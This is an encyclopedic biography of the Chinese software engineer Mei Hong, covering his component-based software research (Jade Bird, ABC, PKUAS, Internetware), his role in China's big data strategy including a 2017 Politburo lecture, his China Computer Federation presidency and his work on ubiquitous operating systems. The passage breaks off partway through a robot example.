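# Mei Hong (梅宏): from software engineering to China's big data strategy

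## Education and software research, 1980 to 2013

Mei Hong (梅宏), born on 20 May 1963 in Guizhou, in southwest China, is a software engineer, a professor at Peking University and an Academician (elected member) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS). *Hong Mei*, Academia Europaea's profile of him as a foreign member, describes CAS membership as the highest academic honour for scientists in China. For most of his career he has worked on one practical problem: how to build large programs from parts already written. Outside computing he is better known for data policy. He lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on big data in 2017, and later became president of the China Computer Federation (CCF), the main professional society of computer scientists in China.

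Mei came to data policy through the state's research programmes. Two of them paid for much of the work described in this section. The 863 programme, named after its founding in March 1986, funded applied technology, and the 973 programme, named after March 1997, funded basic research. Working scientists sit on the expert panels of such programmes and help to plan them. According to the University of Macau's *講者簡介 Speaker Profile*, written for a talk he gave there on big data, Mei was a member and then leader of an 863 panel. He also sat on the panel for a national project on core electronic devices, high-end chips and basic software, and led a national working group on big data standards and the groups that drafted state research plans for cloud computing and big data. The profile gives no dates for these posts, but they make the later invitation less surprising, because the government already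 used him to plan computing research, which had come to include data.

### Training

Mei entered the Nanjing Aeronautical Institute, now Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, in 1980, and earned a bachelor's degree there in 1984 and a master's in 1987. According to an essay by a Peking University alumni association, Sina's *我们不能主动让位* (2026) ("We must not give way of our own accord"), he had the best science marks in his county in the 1980 entrance examination, though as a boy he had meant to become a writer. His student projects were industrial. The first one listed in *Research Projects*, on his Peking University faculty page, is a PC-based controller for a Shanghai machine tool factory. His master's thesis was on an interactive system for nesting, which is fitting the outlines of parts onto a sheet of material with little waste.

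Mei finished his doctorate at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 1992, but it is unclear when he began. *梅宏Hong Mei*, his official CV at Peking University, gives September 1987. The Macau profile gives 1989, after two years as an assistant in Nanjing. The later date is probably right, because the CV's employment section lists him in Nanjing until September 1989, and the project list dates the dissertation from September 1989 to September 1992. Part-time enrolment from 1987 would reconcile the dates, though it appears in none of the records.

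Mei's dissertation covered the design and implementation of a programming language called FOPL. The language combined object-oriented programming, which bundles data with the operations that act on it, with functional programming, which builds programs out of functions much like mathematical ones. The 863 programme helped fund the work. In December 1992 Mei moved to Peking University as a postdoctoral fellow under Yang Fuqing, whom the alumni essay credits with founding software engineering in China.

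### Jade Bird

Yang ran the Jade Bird project (青鸟工程), which was already nine years old when Mei arrived. It is named after a bird in ancient Chinese myth that carries messages for the gods. *Development of Software Engineering*, a paper Yang and Mei wrote for a 2006 conference in Shanghai, traces the project to 1983, when China had almost no software industry. The state funded it through successive five-year plans, and more than 20 institutions and 300 researchers and developers took part. The project aimed to turn programming from a handcraft into industrial production, and to give Chinese companies the tools and standards for it.

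The team's first integrated environment, JB1, came out in 1990 and supported the structured methods of the time. JB2 added object-oriented programming in 1995. JB3, in 1997, focused on reuse and centred on a library of components, which are separately built pieces of software that connect through defined interfaces. The team also built tools to extract components from old programs, classify and retrieve them, and join them together, so that a company would write only what the library lacked. *Software Reuse and Software Component Technology*, a survey by Yang, Mei and Li (1999), predicted that making components would become its own industry, much as other industries have specialised parts suppliers, and saw an opportunity there for China.

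Peking University's *Awards and honors* lists Mei as chief architect of the Jade Bird system, which won a second prize in the State Scientific and Technological Progress Award in 1998. The project list gives him the lesser roles of technical committee member and sub-principal investigator for the state key projects of 1992 to 2000. The alumni essay describes him as one of several technical leads under Yang. He seems to have had a leading role in designing a project that Yang directed.

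The effect of Jade Bird on industry is harder to judge. Yang and Mei wrote in 2006 that most Chinese software companies had come to see component-based development as the key to their success, but they cite no survey. They report that China's software revenue rose from $7.17 billion in 2000 to $27.81 billion in 2004, or from 1.20% to 3.55% of the world total, but these figures cover the whole industry and do not measure what Jade Bird contributed. Their more concrete evidence is that public component libraries were running in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and several other cities, although they do not say how many companies took components from them.

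Peking University's *Work Experience* lists Mei as associate professor from November 1994 and full professor from August 1997. From March 1999 to April 2000 he was a visiting scientist at Bell Labs, then the research arm of the American telephone equipment maker Lucent. He became vice-dean of Peking University's School of Electronics Engineering and Computer Science in 2002 and dean in 2006. He also directed the university's Institute of Software from 2003 to 2012 and, from 2007, a Ministry of Education laboratory for high-confidence software, meaning software that users can safely rely on.

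Mei evidently remained dean for over a year after he became a vice president of Shanghai Jiao Tong University in March 2013. Peking University and Academia Europaea both date the end of his deanship to July 2014, and a Peking University notice about an honour he received later in 2013 still calls him dean. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Mei Hong*, however, implies that he gave up the deanship when he became vice president.

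### Architecture-Based Component Composition

Developers with a library of components still needed a way to assemble them into a system. Designers could plan this with a software architecture, a high-level drawing of a system that shows its components, the connectors between them and the constraints on both. But programmers tended to stop using the drawing once they began to write code. Commercial middleware, the layer between the operating system and applications that lets programs on different machines work together, offered standard ways to plug in components but little guidance on the overall design. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2002), a group that included Mei and Yang, proposed combining the two. Their method, Architecture-Based Component Composition (ABC), uses the architecture as the blueprint and off-the-shelf middleware as the platform on which the finished system runs.

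*A software architecture centric engineering approach for Internetware* (Mei, Huang and colleagues, 2006) gives the fullest account of the method. Analysts first write down the requirements as "features", which are properties a customer would recognise, such as e-mail notification when an order goes through. One feature may need several components, and one component may serve several features, so a direct map between them soon becomes hard to follow. ABC therefore puts "responsibilities" between them, each a coherent block of program specification that one developer could take on. Each feature breaks down into several responsibilities, and each component takes on several. Designers cluster the responsibilities to get a first draft of the architecture.

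Developers then refine the draft into a full design. In the composition phase, they look for existing components that fit each part of the design, and tools generate code frameworks for the parts that have no match. At deployment, a tool can fill in most of the settings that an administrator would otherwise enter by hand, because those settings follow from the design. Unusually, the architecture stays in use after the system goes live. It serves as a model of the running program, and maintenance staff work on the program by editing the model.

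For that last step the group needed special middleware, because ordinary middleware hides its workings, which is convenient for programmers but makes a live system harder to change. *PKUAS* (Mei and Huang, 2004) describes an application server (a program that hosts the components of business software written in Java) that exposes its own state as an architectural model. A change in either the model or the program immediately produces the corresponding change in the other, a link that Mei and Huang call a causal connection. Such a system is called reflective.

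### A payment component fails

The 2006 paper uses an online pet shop as its running example. A customer's order goes from the shop front to an order centre, then to an administration part, which charges the customer's credit card or rejects the order. Approved orders go to a supplier, who ships the animal. Suppose the component that charges cards starts returning errors and the shop cannot close for repairs.

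With PKUAS the maintainer would first see the component in the model, along with figures such as the number of calls and the average response time. She would then order a replacement of its implementation. The interface stays the same, so the order centre needs no change. Java by itself will not load a second version of a class under a name already in use. To get around this PKUAS gives each component its own class loaders, the pieces of software that bring code into memory, and swaps the loader along with the code. What happens next depends on what each running copy of the component is doing at that moment, as Mei and Huang set out:

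| State of the running copy | What PKUAS does |
|---|---|
| Code loaded, no copy yet | Loads the new code |
| Idle | Also releases the old copy and creates a new one |
| Tied to one customer's session | Also restores the stored attributes |
| Inside an unfinished transaction | Also restores the transaction's context |
| Executing a call | Does not support replacement |

The last row matters for the example because, under this scheme, the maintainer can replace a payment component only between calls. She can replace one that returns errors, since it still finishes each call, but not one that hangs halfway through a charge, since it never leaves the "executing" state.

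Mei and colleagues also describe a variant in which the developers install two implementations in advance and the server uses a rule to choose which one handles each request. In their example, one version keeps data in memory, which is faster, and the other goes to the database each time, which needs less memory. In the design discussion, the system should stop buffering data once it has used more than 80% of its memory, but the sample rules later in the paper instead switch to the cached version at exactly that point. The example illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence that it improved a real shop.

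Mei and Huang ran one performance test. On a PC with an 800 MHz Pentium III processor and 256 MB of memory, a client program sent a string of text to a simple component, which printed it and sent it back. With the architectural model present but passive, response times were about the same as without it. When the model also recorded the minimum, maximum and average response time of every call, delay rose by 3% to 5%. Mei and Huang argue that the percentage would be lower in practice, since real components do more work per call and the recording takes the same time regardless. This is reasonable, but the test covered only the overhead of monitoring a component. It did not measure how long it takes to replace one or how many requests fail during the replacement.

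Another limit of PKUAS was that only software running on it could benefit. In *Supporting runtime software architecture* (2011), Song, Huang and colleagues, including Mei, set out to attach the same kind of model to existing systems through the management interfaces those systems already have. Their small example is a desktop computer that sends files to three devices over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and cable. If the Wi-Fi signal is weak, the administrator changes that link to Bluetooth in the model, and the real connection changes to match.

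The difficulty is that the model and the system can both change at once. Song and colleagues treat the problem as a function. It takes the model before the administrator's edit (*a*ₒ), the model after it (*a*꜀) and the current system state (*s*꜀), and returns a new model and a new system state (*a*ₛ, *s*ₛ). They require four properties of it:

- The resulting model and system must agree, so that the pair (*a*ₛ, *s*ₛ) belongs to a relation *R* that the developer has specified.
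- Looking must not disturb: if *a*ₒ = *a*꜀, then *s*ₛ = *s*꜀.
- The administrator's edits must survive: *a*꜀ − *a*ₒ ⊆ *a*ₛ − *a*ₒ.
- If the edited model and the system already agree, neither changes.

Without the second condition, if a device had switched from Wi-Fi to Bluetooth by itself, a synchroniser could restore agreement by forcing it back to Wi-Fi, and the administrator would never learn of the switch. Changes can also fail, for instance when a device is out of Bluetooth range, so the tool reads the system again after each change to check what took effect. The group applied the tool to JOnAS, an open-source Java application server, among other systems.

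Published accounts of ABC as a whole name users but give few results. Mei and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had applied it "experimentally" to the model of the information system for the 2008 Beijing Olympics and to loan management in commercial banks. *Progress in whole-lifecycle software architecture modeling* (2014), a summary from the publisher Science China Press, adds a military information system. Neither publication compares ABC with ordinary development in cost, time or number of faults. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the method could work on large projects, but not that it worked better than the alternatives.

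### Internetware

All of this assumes that one organisation owns the parts. The pet shop can replace its payment component because the shop owns it. If an outside company provides the payment service, the shop cannot change the code, may not know when the company changes it, and has to look for another provider if the service disappears. Mei and his colleagues called this kind of software Internetware (网构软件). The term goes back to *浅论软件技术发展* ("A brief discussion of the development of software technology"), an early-2000s paper by Yang, Mei and other researchers at Peking University, Nanjing University and the CAS.

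*Internetware* (Mei and Liu, 2011) defines internetware as a set of autonomous software entities spread over the internet, together with connectors that let them collaborate in various ways. Such software should be autonomous, cooperative, aware of its situation, able to evolve while it runs, emergent and trustworthy. Mei and Liu illustrate "emergent" with an epidemic. China's disease control centre normally has no fixed link to airports, hotels or hospitals, but when a passenger appears to have H1N1 influenza, its system must request the passenger list from the airport, book hotel rooms for isolation and alert a hospital. Nobody designs this combined system in advance, so it has to form from existing services when the need arises. Development therefore runs from the bottom up, starting with whatever is available.

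The Peking University group built its version out of ABC. Its basic unit is an "autonomous component", which has an ordinary external interface and an internal set of rules and plans. Mei and colleagues describe the component's behaviour in two steps. A condition on the environment *E* activates a goal *G*, written f(E) → Activate(G), and a plan then maps the goal to a sequence of actions, G → S*. A request that matches no active rule may get no answer. A payment service could therefore decline work under conditions its owner has set, and the architecture of a shop using the service would have to allow for that. Researchers at Nanjing University used software agents instead of extended components.

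The 973 programme funded two consecutive projects on Internetware, from 2002 to 2008 and from 2009, and Mei was chief scientist of both. About 80 researchers from universities, CAS institutes and IBM's research laboratory in China took part. Mei and Liu count more than 100 papers in leading journals and conferences, and some of the middleware code went into an open-source application server. They also point out that IBM adopted some Internetware ideas in its 2010 technology forecast. This is limited evidence of the work's influence, because IBM took part in the research and Mei's project list includes joint research with the company from 2007 on.

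A sceptic could say that Internetware was mostly a new name for things others were already studying, such as web services, software agents and self-managing systems. Mei and Liu partly concede this, writing that its features "might not be totally new", but they argue that it is a new paradigm because one framework should cover the development, operation and quality of such software together. They also acknowledge that research had dealt with what Internetware is, how to build it and how to run it, but that how well it performs still had to be settled before wide use. That is a large question to leave open after ten years of work, though they note that object-oriented programming developed in a similar order.

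### Recognition

In 2013 Shanghai Jiao Tong University listed Mei as chief scientist of both the 863 programme's expert committee for computing technology and a ministry working group on standards for software components. The State Council had given his research second prizes in three different national awards, for the internet-based component library platform in 2006, the PKUAS technology in 2008 and ABC in 2012.

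The CCF elected Mei as one of its first ten Fellows in 2010, and the CAS elected him in 2011. In 2012 he received the Prize for Scientific and Technological Progress from the Ho Leung Ho Lee Foundation, a Hong Kong body that rewards Chinese scientists. The World Academy of Sciences, which promotes science in developing countries, elected him in 2013. According to Peking University, he was the first member from his school and the only Chinese scientist among that year's six new members in engineering. The academy's biographical note highlights ABC as a way to automate work throughout the life of a component-based system.

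After Mei moved to Shanghai, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body based in the United States, named him a Fellow in 2014 for "research and practices on software architecture and component-based software engineering". The IEEE Computer Society gave him a Technical Achievement Award in 2015 for component-based software reuse and standardisation. Neither citation mentions data, the subject on which he addressed the Politburo in 2017.

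## University administration and the national big data strategy, 2013 to 2019

Mei's main job in these six years was university administration. He was vice president for research at Shanghai Jiao Tong University from March 2013 to June 2016. In July 2016 he moved to the Beijing Institute of Technology, where, according to Academia Europaea, he was responsible for human resources and international collaboration. He stayed until 2019 and rose to executive vice president, a title usually held by the president's senior deputy. The University of Macau used that title for him, but the Party's newspaper still called him vice president in December 2017, so the promotion probably came after that.

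He also continued to direct the laboratory for high-confidence software at Peking University, and his most important prize of the period, in 2018, was for work with colleagues there. He took part in data policy through government committees and through a strategy that the central government adopted while he was in Shanghai. Neither of his vice-presidencies put him in charge of data policy.

### The 2015 outline

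In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out its goals for data over the next five to ten years in the *Outline of Operations to Stimulate the Development of Big Data*. The outline used "big data" to mean both large, varied and fast-moving collections of data and the technology for storing, linking and analysing them to find out something new. It called data a "fundamental strategic national resource". China had more internet users than any other country, and the State Council considered the data they produced a national advantage.

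It also listed several obstacles: government departments did not open or share enough of their data, the domestic industry was weak, there was no overall plan, the law lagged behind, and people were using big data in too few fields.

The State Council dealt with closed government data first. Chinese ministries had built their computer systems separately, many of them under a series of "Golden" projects such as Golden Taxation, Golden Customs and Golden Land. Each system served its own department. A company that moved to a new address might therefore have to report the change to several offices, each with its own record of the company. Chinese officials call such systems "information islands". The State Council set deadlines for connecting them:

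| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| End of 2017 | Settle what each department shares, within what limits and by what method |
| End of 2018 | Link central government systems, including the Golden ones, through one exchange platform |
| End of 2018 | Open a single national platform where the public can obtain government data |
| 2018 | Complete shared databases of the population, of organisations, and of land and natural resources |

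It also barred most governments below city level from building new isolated systems, and told departments to merge small, inefficient data centres.

The table covers two reforms, sharing data between government departments and opening it to the public. When departments share data, each gives up some control over its own records, but the data stays inside the government. Opening data to the public also raises questions of privacy and security, and the State Council made legal protection of both a precondition. It named the fields whose data should be opened first, including transport, health care, employment, education and air quality.

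The economic aims were broader and harder to check. Officials were to use big data to forecast the economy, manufacturers were to modernise with it, and China was to produce leading companies and smaller specialised ones. The State Council named Guizhou, Mei's home province, as a site for regional trials. President Xi Jinping had visited a big data exhibition centre in the provincial capital that June, according to a November 2015 report by Zhejiang Online. By that November, a Party plenum had written a "national big data strategy" into its proposals for the next five-year plan. China Daily's *National big data strategy* (2017) dates the strategy to that plan, which covered 2016 to 2020.

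### Mei's committees

Mei was already working on the subject when the outline appeared. His *Personal Homepage* lists him as co-chief scientist of the expert committee for the state project "Chinese Cloud" from 2012 to 2015. Cloud computing, in which many users share data centres, was a natural next subject for a specialist in middleware because it also depends on software that manages programs spread over many machines. Those data centres also hold most large collections of data.

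In 2014 Mei became head of the national working group on big data standards, which belongs to China's committee for information technology standards. Without common standards, two departments can connect their databases and still fail to match records, for example because one identifies a company by its tax number and the other by its name. Such a working group has considerable influence over technical detail because it decides what goes into a draft standard. The state standards authority approves and publishes the final version. Most Chinese standards in this field are voluntary.

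From 2015 Mei was chief scientist for cloud computing and big data in the National Key Research and Development Program, which absorbed the 863 and 973 programmes. According to the Macau profile, he led both the group that drafted the plan for this area and the general expert group that followed it. The drafters propose which problems to fund and in what order, while the science ministry approves the plan and remains responsible for the funds. Experts probably have most influence at the drafting stage, since a topic missing from the plan is unlikely to be funded later.

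Mei led the group that made the case for a big data project under "Science and Technology Innovation 2030", a set of long-term national projects, and wrote a plan for carrying it out. Only the central government could authorise the project. He also directed the big data task force of the China Computer Federation. The task force could bring researchers together and publish recommendations, but it had no power over public money or regulation.

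Mei also held several broader advisory posts. From 2013 to 2018 he was deputy head of the advisory board for the state project on chips and basic software, and he sat on a committee that advised ministries on new industries. In 2016 he became deputy head of the education ministry's science and technology committee. Working scientists can give a government expert advice, but they may favour the problems their own groups study, and Mei's group was working on how to connect information systems. His CVs do not record what rules on conflicts of interest applied.

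### Three stages of informatization

Mei explained why data had become so important in a public lecture whose title means "Informatization 3.0 and big data". He gave it on 22 April in either 2015 or 2016, while he was still in Shanghai. Informatization (信息化) is the usual Chinese word for the spread of computing through the economy and government. As Mei, in *信息化 3.0 与大数据*, divided it, the process has three stages:

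- **Informatization 1.0** is digitisation, and its typical application runs on a single machine.
- **Informatization 2.0** is networking, when applications connect to each other.
- **Informatization 3.0** is what he called the "smart" stage, when people mine data in depth and combine data from different sources.

A hospital could pass through all three stages. It might begin by keeping the pharmacy's stock list on a computer. In the second stage, it connects the pharmacy, the laboratory and the wards, so that a doctor can order a test from her desk. In the third, researchers combine the hospital's records with those of fifty others and find that a drug works badly for one group of patients.

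Mei said China was just entering the third stage. He used the scheme to interpret "Internet Plus", a 2015 government policy for bringing the internet into traditional industries, which he discussed as infrastructure, as a way of thinking and as a guide to action. In the abstract for his later talk in Macau, he attributed big data to the internet, which had carried computing almost everywhere, and to the falling cost of computing. On this account, much of the data was a by-product. The pharmacy, for example, bought its computer to track stock and in the process accumulated a ten-year record of what it dispensed.

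The scheme somewhat oversimplifies the history. Companies and scientists were mining data long before 2015, and the State Council's complaints about unconnected systems suggest that much of the Chinese government had yet to finish the second stage. But the scheme is useful for explaining why the third stage is difficult. The data that researchers want to combine sits in systems from the first two stages, each built for one department. Even a department that is willing to share its data may have software that provides no way to do it.

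### The Politburo session of December 2017

On 8 December 2017, Mei lectured the Politburo on the national big data strategy at its second collective study session since that autumn's Party congress. The Politburo has held these sessions regularly since 2002. According to the East Asian Institute's *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), they are part of the Party's effort to "build a learning party", and their topics, which range from Marxist theory to defence and new technology, are closely related to policymaking.

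The front-page *People's Daily* report two days later describes Mei's part in one sentence, saying that he explained the subject and offered opinions and suggestions. It adds that the members listened carefully, held a discussion and heard a speech by Xi. The newspaper had used almost the same words in October 2016, when Wei Shaojun, a microelectronics professor at Tsinghua University, lectured on internet strategy. They recur in the official account of a later session on AI, at which Gao Wen of Peking University lectured; DigiChina's *Translation* gives that account in English. The wording is standard, so it does not show what Mei recommended. The English report by Xinhua (2017), the state news agency, does not mention him, and no text of the lecture appears to be public.

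The newspaper did set out Xi's instructions at length. *President Xi Emphasizes Importance of Big Data*, a summary by USITO, which represents American technology companies in China, groups the instructions into five tasks.

The first task was to develop the technology and the industry. Xi wanted breakthroughs in core technology and a supply chain under China's own control, with the market in the leading role. The second was to build an economy in which data is a key input, especially in manufacturing. The third was to create a nationwide data-sharing platform for government and connect government systems with data held by companies. The fourth was to improve public services such as schools, medicine, housing and poverty relief, with offices sharing data so that citizens would make fewer trips between them. The last was security, which included protecting critical networks and personal privacy,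 and setting rules on who owns data and how others may obtain or trade it. Xi added that officials at every level should treat collecting, analysing and using data as a basic job skill.

Most of these instructions were older than the 2017 session, so it is doubtful that they were a summary of Mei's advice. The State Council had asked for shared government data in 2015. At the October 2016 session Xi had already called for coordination across levels of government, regions, systems, departments and lines of work, and he repeated the same list in 2017. He also knew of resistance to data sharing. In April 2016 he told a meeting on internet policy that experts had complained of departments and industries putting their own interests first. One phrase gives some support to the idea that Xi drew on Mei's advice. He opened by calling big data a new stage of informatization, which is close to the thesis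 of Mei's earlier lecture, but Mei was not the only person in Chinese policy circles who thought in such stages.

The instruction on ownership and trading has no equivalent in the report of the 2016 session. It fits well with Mei's later interests, as Economic Daily's *Trusted Data Spaces Are the Vehicle and Enabler of Data Governance* (2025) reports his remarks on arrangements for exchanging data under agreed controls, but it is unknown whether he raised the matter in 2017. The lecture most likely helped leaders understand a policy they had already chosen, and perhaps shaped some of its details.

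Outside observers paid more attention to the political signal. The Sinocism newsletter *Vice-Premier Liu He?* said that the Party saw big data as the solution to many of China's problems, and predicted that an investment boom already under way would grow. The timing of the session also suggests that work on data sharing was unfinished. Departments were supposed to settle the terms of sharing by the end of that month, yet Xi was still telling them to break down the barriers between their systems.

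### The 2018 invention award

Mei's group had been working on those barriers from the technical side. In 2016 the education ministry gave the group an award for its technology for connecting information systems. In 2017 the Chinese Institute of Electronics gave a top prize to the project "The Resource Reflection Mechanism and High-Efficient Interoperability Technologies for Cloud-Client Convergence Systems", which also won the first-class State Technological Invention Award for 2018, with Mei as principal investigator. According to Mei's *Personal Homepage*, this was the first time computer scientists had won the first prize since the award began in 1979. Xiong, in *Awards, Honors, and Grants*, where he lists himself as the sixth co-winner, calls it the first in Peking University's history.

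In the paper's title, "cloud-client" describes systems that run partly on remote servers and partly on the user's device. "Interoperability" means that separate systems can exchange data and use each other's functions. "Reflection" is the live link between a program and its model. The group had built this link into PKUAS and, in 2011, extended it to systems with management interfaces. An old departmental system may not run on PKUAS or have such interfaces.

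Suppose a hospital keeps its test results in a program from 2005. The supplier has closed, nobody has the source code, and a clinic across town needs the results. The hospital could pay programmers to rebuild the system, which is slow and expensive. It could read the database directly, but it would have to guess what each table means and would bypass the program's checks on who may see what. Staff could also copy the results by hand.

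Reflection offers another way. The award listings name the invention without describing its steps, but the group's earlier papers suggest a procedure along these lines:

1. A technician looks up one patient's results through the normal screen. Monitoring software records what the program does, including the requests it sends to the server and where the answers appear in memory.
2. From this record, tools build a model of the things involved, such as patients, tests and results.
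3. The tools tie the model to the running program. When someone reads a result in the model, the old program carries out the same lookup it performed for the technician.
4. Developers put an ordinary web interface in front of the model. The clinic's software sends a patient number and receives the result, without any knowledge of the 2005 program.

Song and colleagues' rule that observing a system must not disturb it would also matter here, because a clinic that reads a test result should never alter the hospital's record of it.

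A method like this can do only what a user of the old program could already do, so it would not produce a statistical report that the program never offered. An update to the program could break the link. A department that does not want to share its data can still refuse to let the technician in. The technique would help most where departments are willing to cooperate but their software makes sharing difficult.

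The group turned the research into a product. In November 2018 Huang Gang, Mei's co-author on PKUAS, presented the YanCloud platform at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen as a technology for "opening information islands". Peking University had developed it with a company called Beijing Internetware. China Daily's *15 cutting-edge technologies debut at WIC* (2018) mentions uses in energy, textiles and food. It gives no figures for the time or money saved, or for how often the extracted data was wrong, so the "high-efficient" in the project's title is hard to assess. The prize is better evidence, because first-class awards are rare. However, it came from the State Council, which had identified information islands as a national problem three years earlier, and the project's fit with that policy may have helped it win. Huang's team continued this line of work, and in 2022 the conference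 selected its "Internet of Data" as a leading achievement, according to Peking University (2022).

Academia Europaea elected Mei a foreign member in its informatics section in 2018. It lists software systems for cloud computing and big data among his fields, alongside his older subjects.

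## The China Computer Federation, operating-system research and present posts, 2019 to 2026

Mei left the Beijing Institute of Technology in 2019. Within a year he had become president of the China Computer Federation (CCF) and, by one account, a vice president of the military's highest research academy. His research had moved from middleware to operating systems, a term he uses much more broadly than most engineers do.

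### The federation presidency

Mei had worked in the federation for almost twenty years before he led it. Peking University's *Society and industry* lists him in the federation's working group for young members from 2000, as head of its software engineering committee from 2001 to 2008, and then as head of its system software committee until 2015. He directed the federation's big data task force from 2016 to 2020.

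The federation elected Mei president at its twelfth members' congress, held in Suzhou on 19 and 20 October 2019. Peking University's *Prof. Hong Mei Elected to be the President of CCF* (2019) dates the election to the 20th. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which had three professors elected to the new council, reports that ordinary members had chosen the representatives, who then elected the council by secret ballot. It adds that candidates for the council's executive seats gave campaign speeches. CCF reports that more than 450 representatives and board candidates elected Mei, but fewer people may have voted for president, since the same figure appears elsewhere as the attendance. Neither account gives the vote count or names a rival candidate.

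The congress has more formal power than the president. It drafts and amends the federation's constitution, elects the board and a supervisory council, and evaluates the board's work. The president chairs the board, so Mei could set priorities and speak for the profession, but he probably needed the board's support for anything substantial. The federation's routine work is professional. In 2020, for example, it was promoting its annual congress, calling for nominations for an AI award it gives jointly with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society, and turning its task force on speech and dialogue processing into a full technical committee.

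Accounts differ on whether Mei's presidency ended in 2023 or 2024, but the federation's own notices support 2024. CCF (2020) announced Mei's inauguration as president on 12 January 2020, and CCF (2024) describes the ceremony in Beijing on 27 January 2024 at which Sun Ninghui took over. The ceremony included Sun's oath on the constitution and the handover of the federation's seal. The 2023 date may come from the election of Sun's board, if it was held the autumn before he took office, as Mei's was.

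The federation had over 70,000 professional members in 2020, and Sun spoke of 100,000 in 2024. Going by these round numbers, membership grew by roughly 40% while Mei was president, though it is unclear how much of that growth he brought about. Sun said at the ceremony that the new board would have to move from the quantity of activities to their quality and strengthen the federation's international links.

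One federation project close to Mei's own research is an open community for "ubiquitous operating systems", his term for operating systems that manage more than a single computer. The author notes in *Systematic Survey of AIOS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) list one author, a manager at the Chinese operating-system company Kylin Software, as a member of the community's technical committee. Another author, from the National University of Defense Technology, belongs to a committee on open-source software (software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on), which is probably also part of the federation. But the paper appeared two years after Mei left office, so it does not show that he started either body.

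### The Academy of Military Sciences

According to an unofficial online biography, Mei was a vice president of the Academy of Military Sciences from 2019 to 2023. Its only source for his vice-presidencies is a July 2016 announcement from the Beijing Institute of Technology, which is too early to confirm this appointment.

His institutional profiles do not confirm the academy post either. Peking University's CV omits it and lists him as a professor there from June 2019. He could have held both positions, since he had kept a laboratory at Peking University while vice president of two other universities. The alumni essay on Sina also omits the academy from his titles, but it omits those two universities as well. The post is therefore plausible, but the dates need an official source.

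A 2021 introduction to the academy describes it as the armed forces' highest research institution for military science. The academy researches military theory and defence technology, and advises the Party leadership and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The introduction lists big data among the academy's strongest subjects, along with life sciences, new energy and special materials. It does not name the academy's leaders or indicate what Mei's duties might have been.

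### What "software-defined" means

Mei's operating-system research began before 2019. Engineers were already talking about software-defined networks, storage and data centres. Peking University lists Mei as architect of a "software-defined" cloud management system that won an education ministry award in 2015. *Understanding "software-defined" from an OS perspective* (2017), a short paper from the two institutions where Mei then worked, calls the term one of the hottest buzzwords in information technology and examines what it means.

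For Mei, software-defined X means building an operating system for X, whatever X is. An ordinary operating system virtualises the hardware, so that each program can behave as if it had its own processor and memory. It also makes the hardware programmable, through standard calls that any program can use to open a file or send a message. To do the same for another kind of equipment, engineers take a device with built-in control software and separate it into two parts. One is the basic hardware, with a programming interface. The other is management software, which runs elsewhere and controls the hardware through that interface.

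In *Toward Ubiquitous Operating Systems*, Mei and Guo (2018) argue that existing operating systems, despite their apparent differences, all have "resource virtualization and function programmability". That is a fair observation, but it does not establish Mei's claim that anything with both capabilities is an operating system. His claim is better treated as a proposal for how to use the term. The proposal is useful if it leads the designers of a new system to borrow what operating-system engineers have already worked out, such as how to share a device between programs or stop one program from damaging another.

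Mei also distinguishes "software-defined" from the more common practice of turning a task into software. An office that replaces a paper form with a program gets one application, but if it makes its resources programmable, it gets a platform on which other people can write unplanned applications. The alumni essay argues that most companies turn tasks into software and expect the results of a platform, so they buy dozens of systems and then complain that the data in them does not connect. Mei's group had tackled this problem of "information islands" from the outside, by attaching models to old programs, whereas a software-defined system would provide the interface from the start.

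### The ubiquitous operating system

The ubiquitous operating system (泛在操作系统) applies this approach to people, machines and physical things together. In Mei's definition, the operating system moves from managing a single computing device to managing many kinds of these resources and the ways they combine. He lists sensing, connecting, knowing and controlling as the common functions of such systems. Sensing and controlling are less prominent in an office computer, which mostly works with data that people have typed in, but they are essential when software has to act on the physical world.

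The idea clearly descends from Internetware, whose components also had to find each other and adapt while running. The operating system adds a common layer underneath, so that each application does not need its own code for every device. *Toward Ubiquitous Operating Systems: Lessons from the Field* (2025), an article in the ACM's magazine, argues for such a layer on mobile devices, because without shared infrastructure the developers of every application that runs across several devices must write the communication between them again. It also identifies practical difficulties, such as synchronizing the devices' clocks.

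*A Preliminary Study on the Basic Software of Socio-Cyber-Physical Intelligent Systems* (2025) proposes to extend cloud computing to people and things, so that an application could obtain any of them on demand. People are the hardest resource to fit into this scheme because, unlike servers, they can refuse a request, misunderstand it or leave. An operating system can record who is available and what they have agreed to do, but it cannot virtualise people as it does processors.

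Mei argues that a new generation of operating systems emerges about every twenty years and that the next one is now open to new suppliers, including Chinese ones. Cao Donggang, one of his co-authors, helped to develop XiUOS, an open-source ubiquitous operating system for industrial equipment. At Nanjing University, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a design in which a "software twin" represents each physical resource and a hierarchy breaks complex requests into simpler ones. They illustrate it with a computer assistant, a surveillance network and a disease-control system. The survey by Wu and colleagues appeared in a journal section on ubiquitous operating systems. China's national committee for scientific terms has accepted the name and, according to the alumni essay, credits the concept to Mei's team.

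This is good evidence that researchers have adopted Mei's vocabulary, but weaker evidence that they have adopted the technology, because a group can use the name without using any common code. The name also covers a very wide range of systems. *CrowdOS* (2019) presents an operating system for handing out tasks to crowds of people. The earlier examples it lists include operating systems for a university campus and for large commercial buildings, as well as the Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source system for robots. ROS usually runs on top of Linux, so an engineer who reserves the term "operating system" for software that controls the processor and memory directly would call it middleware.

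### Sending a robot for water

Mei gave two talks on robots in August 2026, according to Sina. He spoke on the 15th at the federation's open-source conference in Chongqing, and on the 28th at the Big Data Expo in Guiyang, where his talk was titled "An operating system for embodied intelligence". "Embodied" AI acts through a physical body. Mei divides it into an embodied brain, which is software, and an embodied body, which is hardware. He wants an operating system between them that hides the differences between bodies, so that developers don't have to write an application for one particular robot.

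He gives the example of a person going to a shop for a bottle of water. She decides on the goal and works out which skills it needs. She also relies on maps, transport and the shop itself, which are public services outside her body. Her body carries out the actions last.

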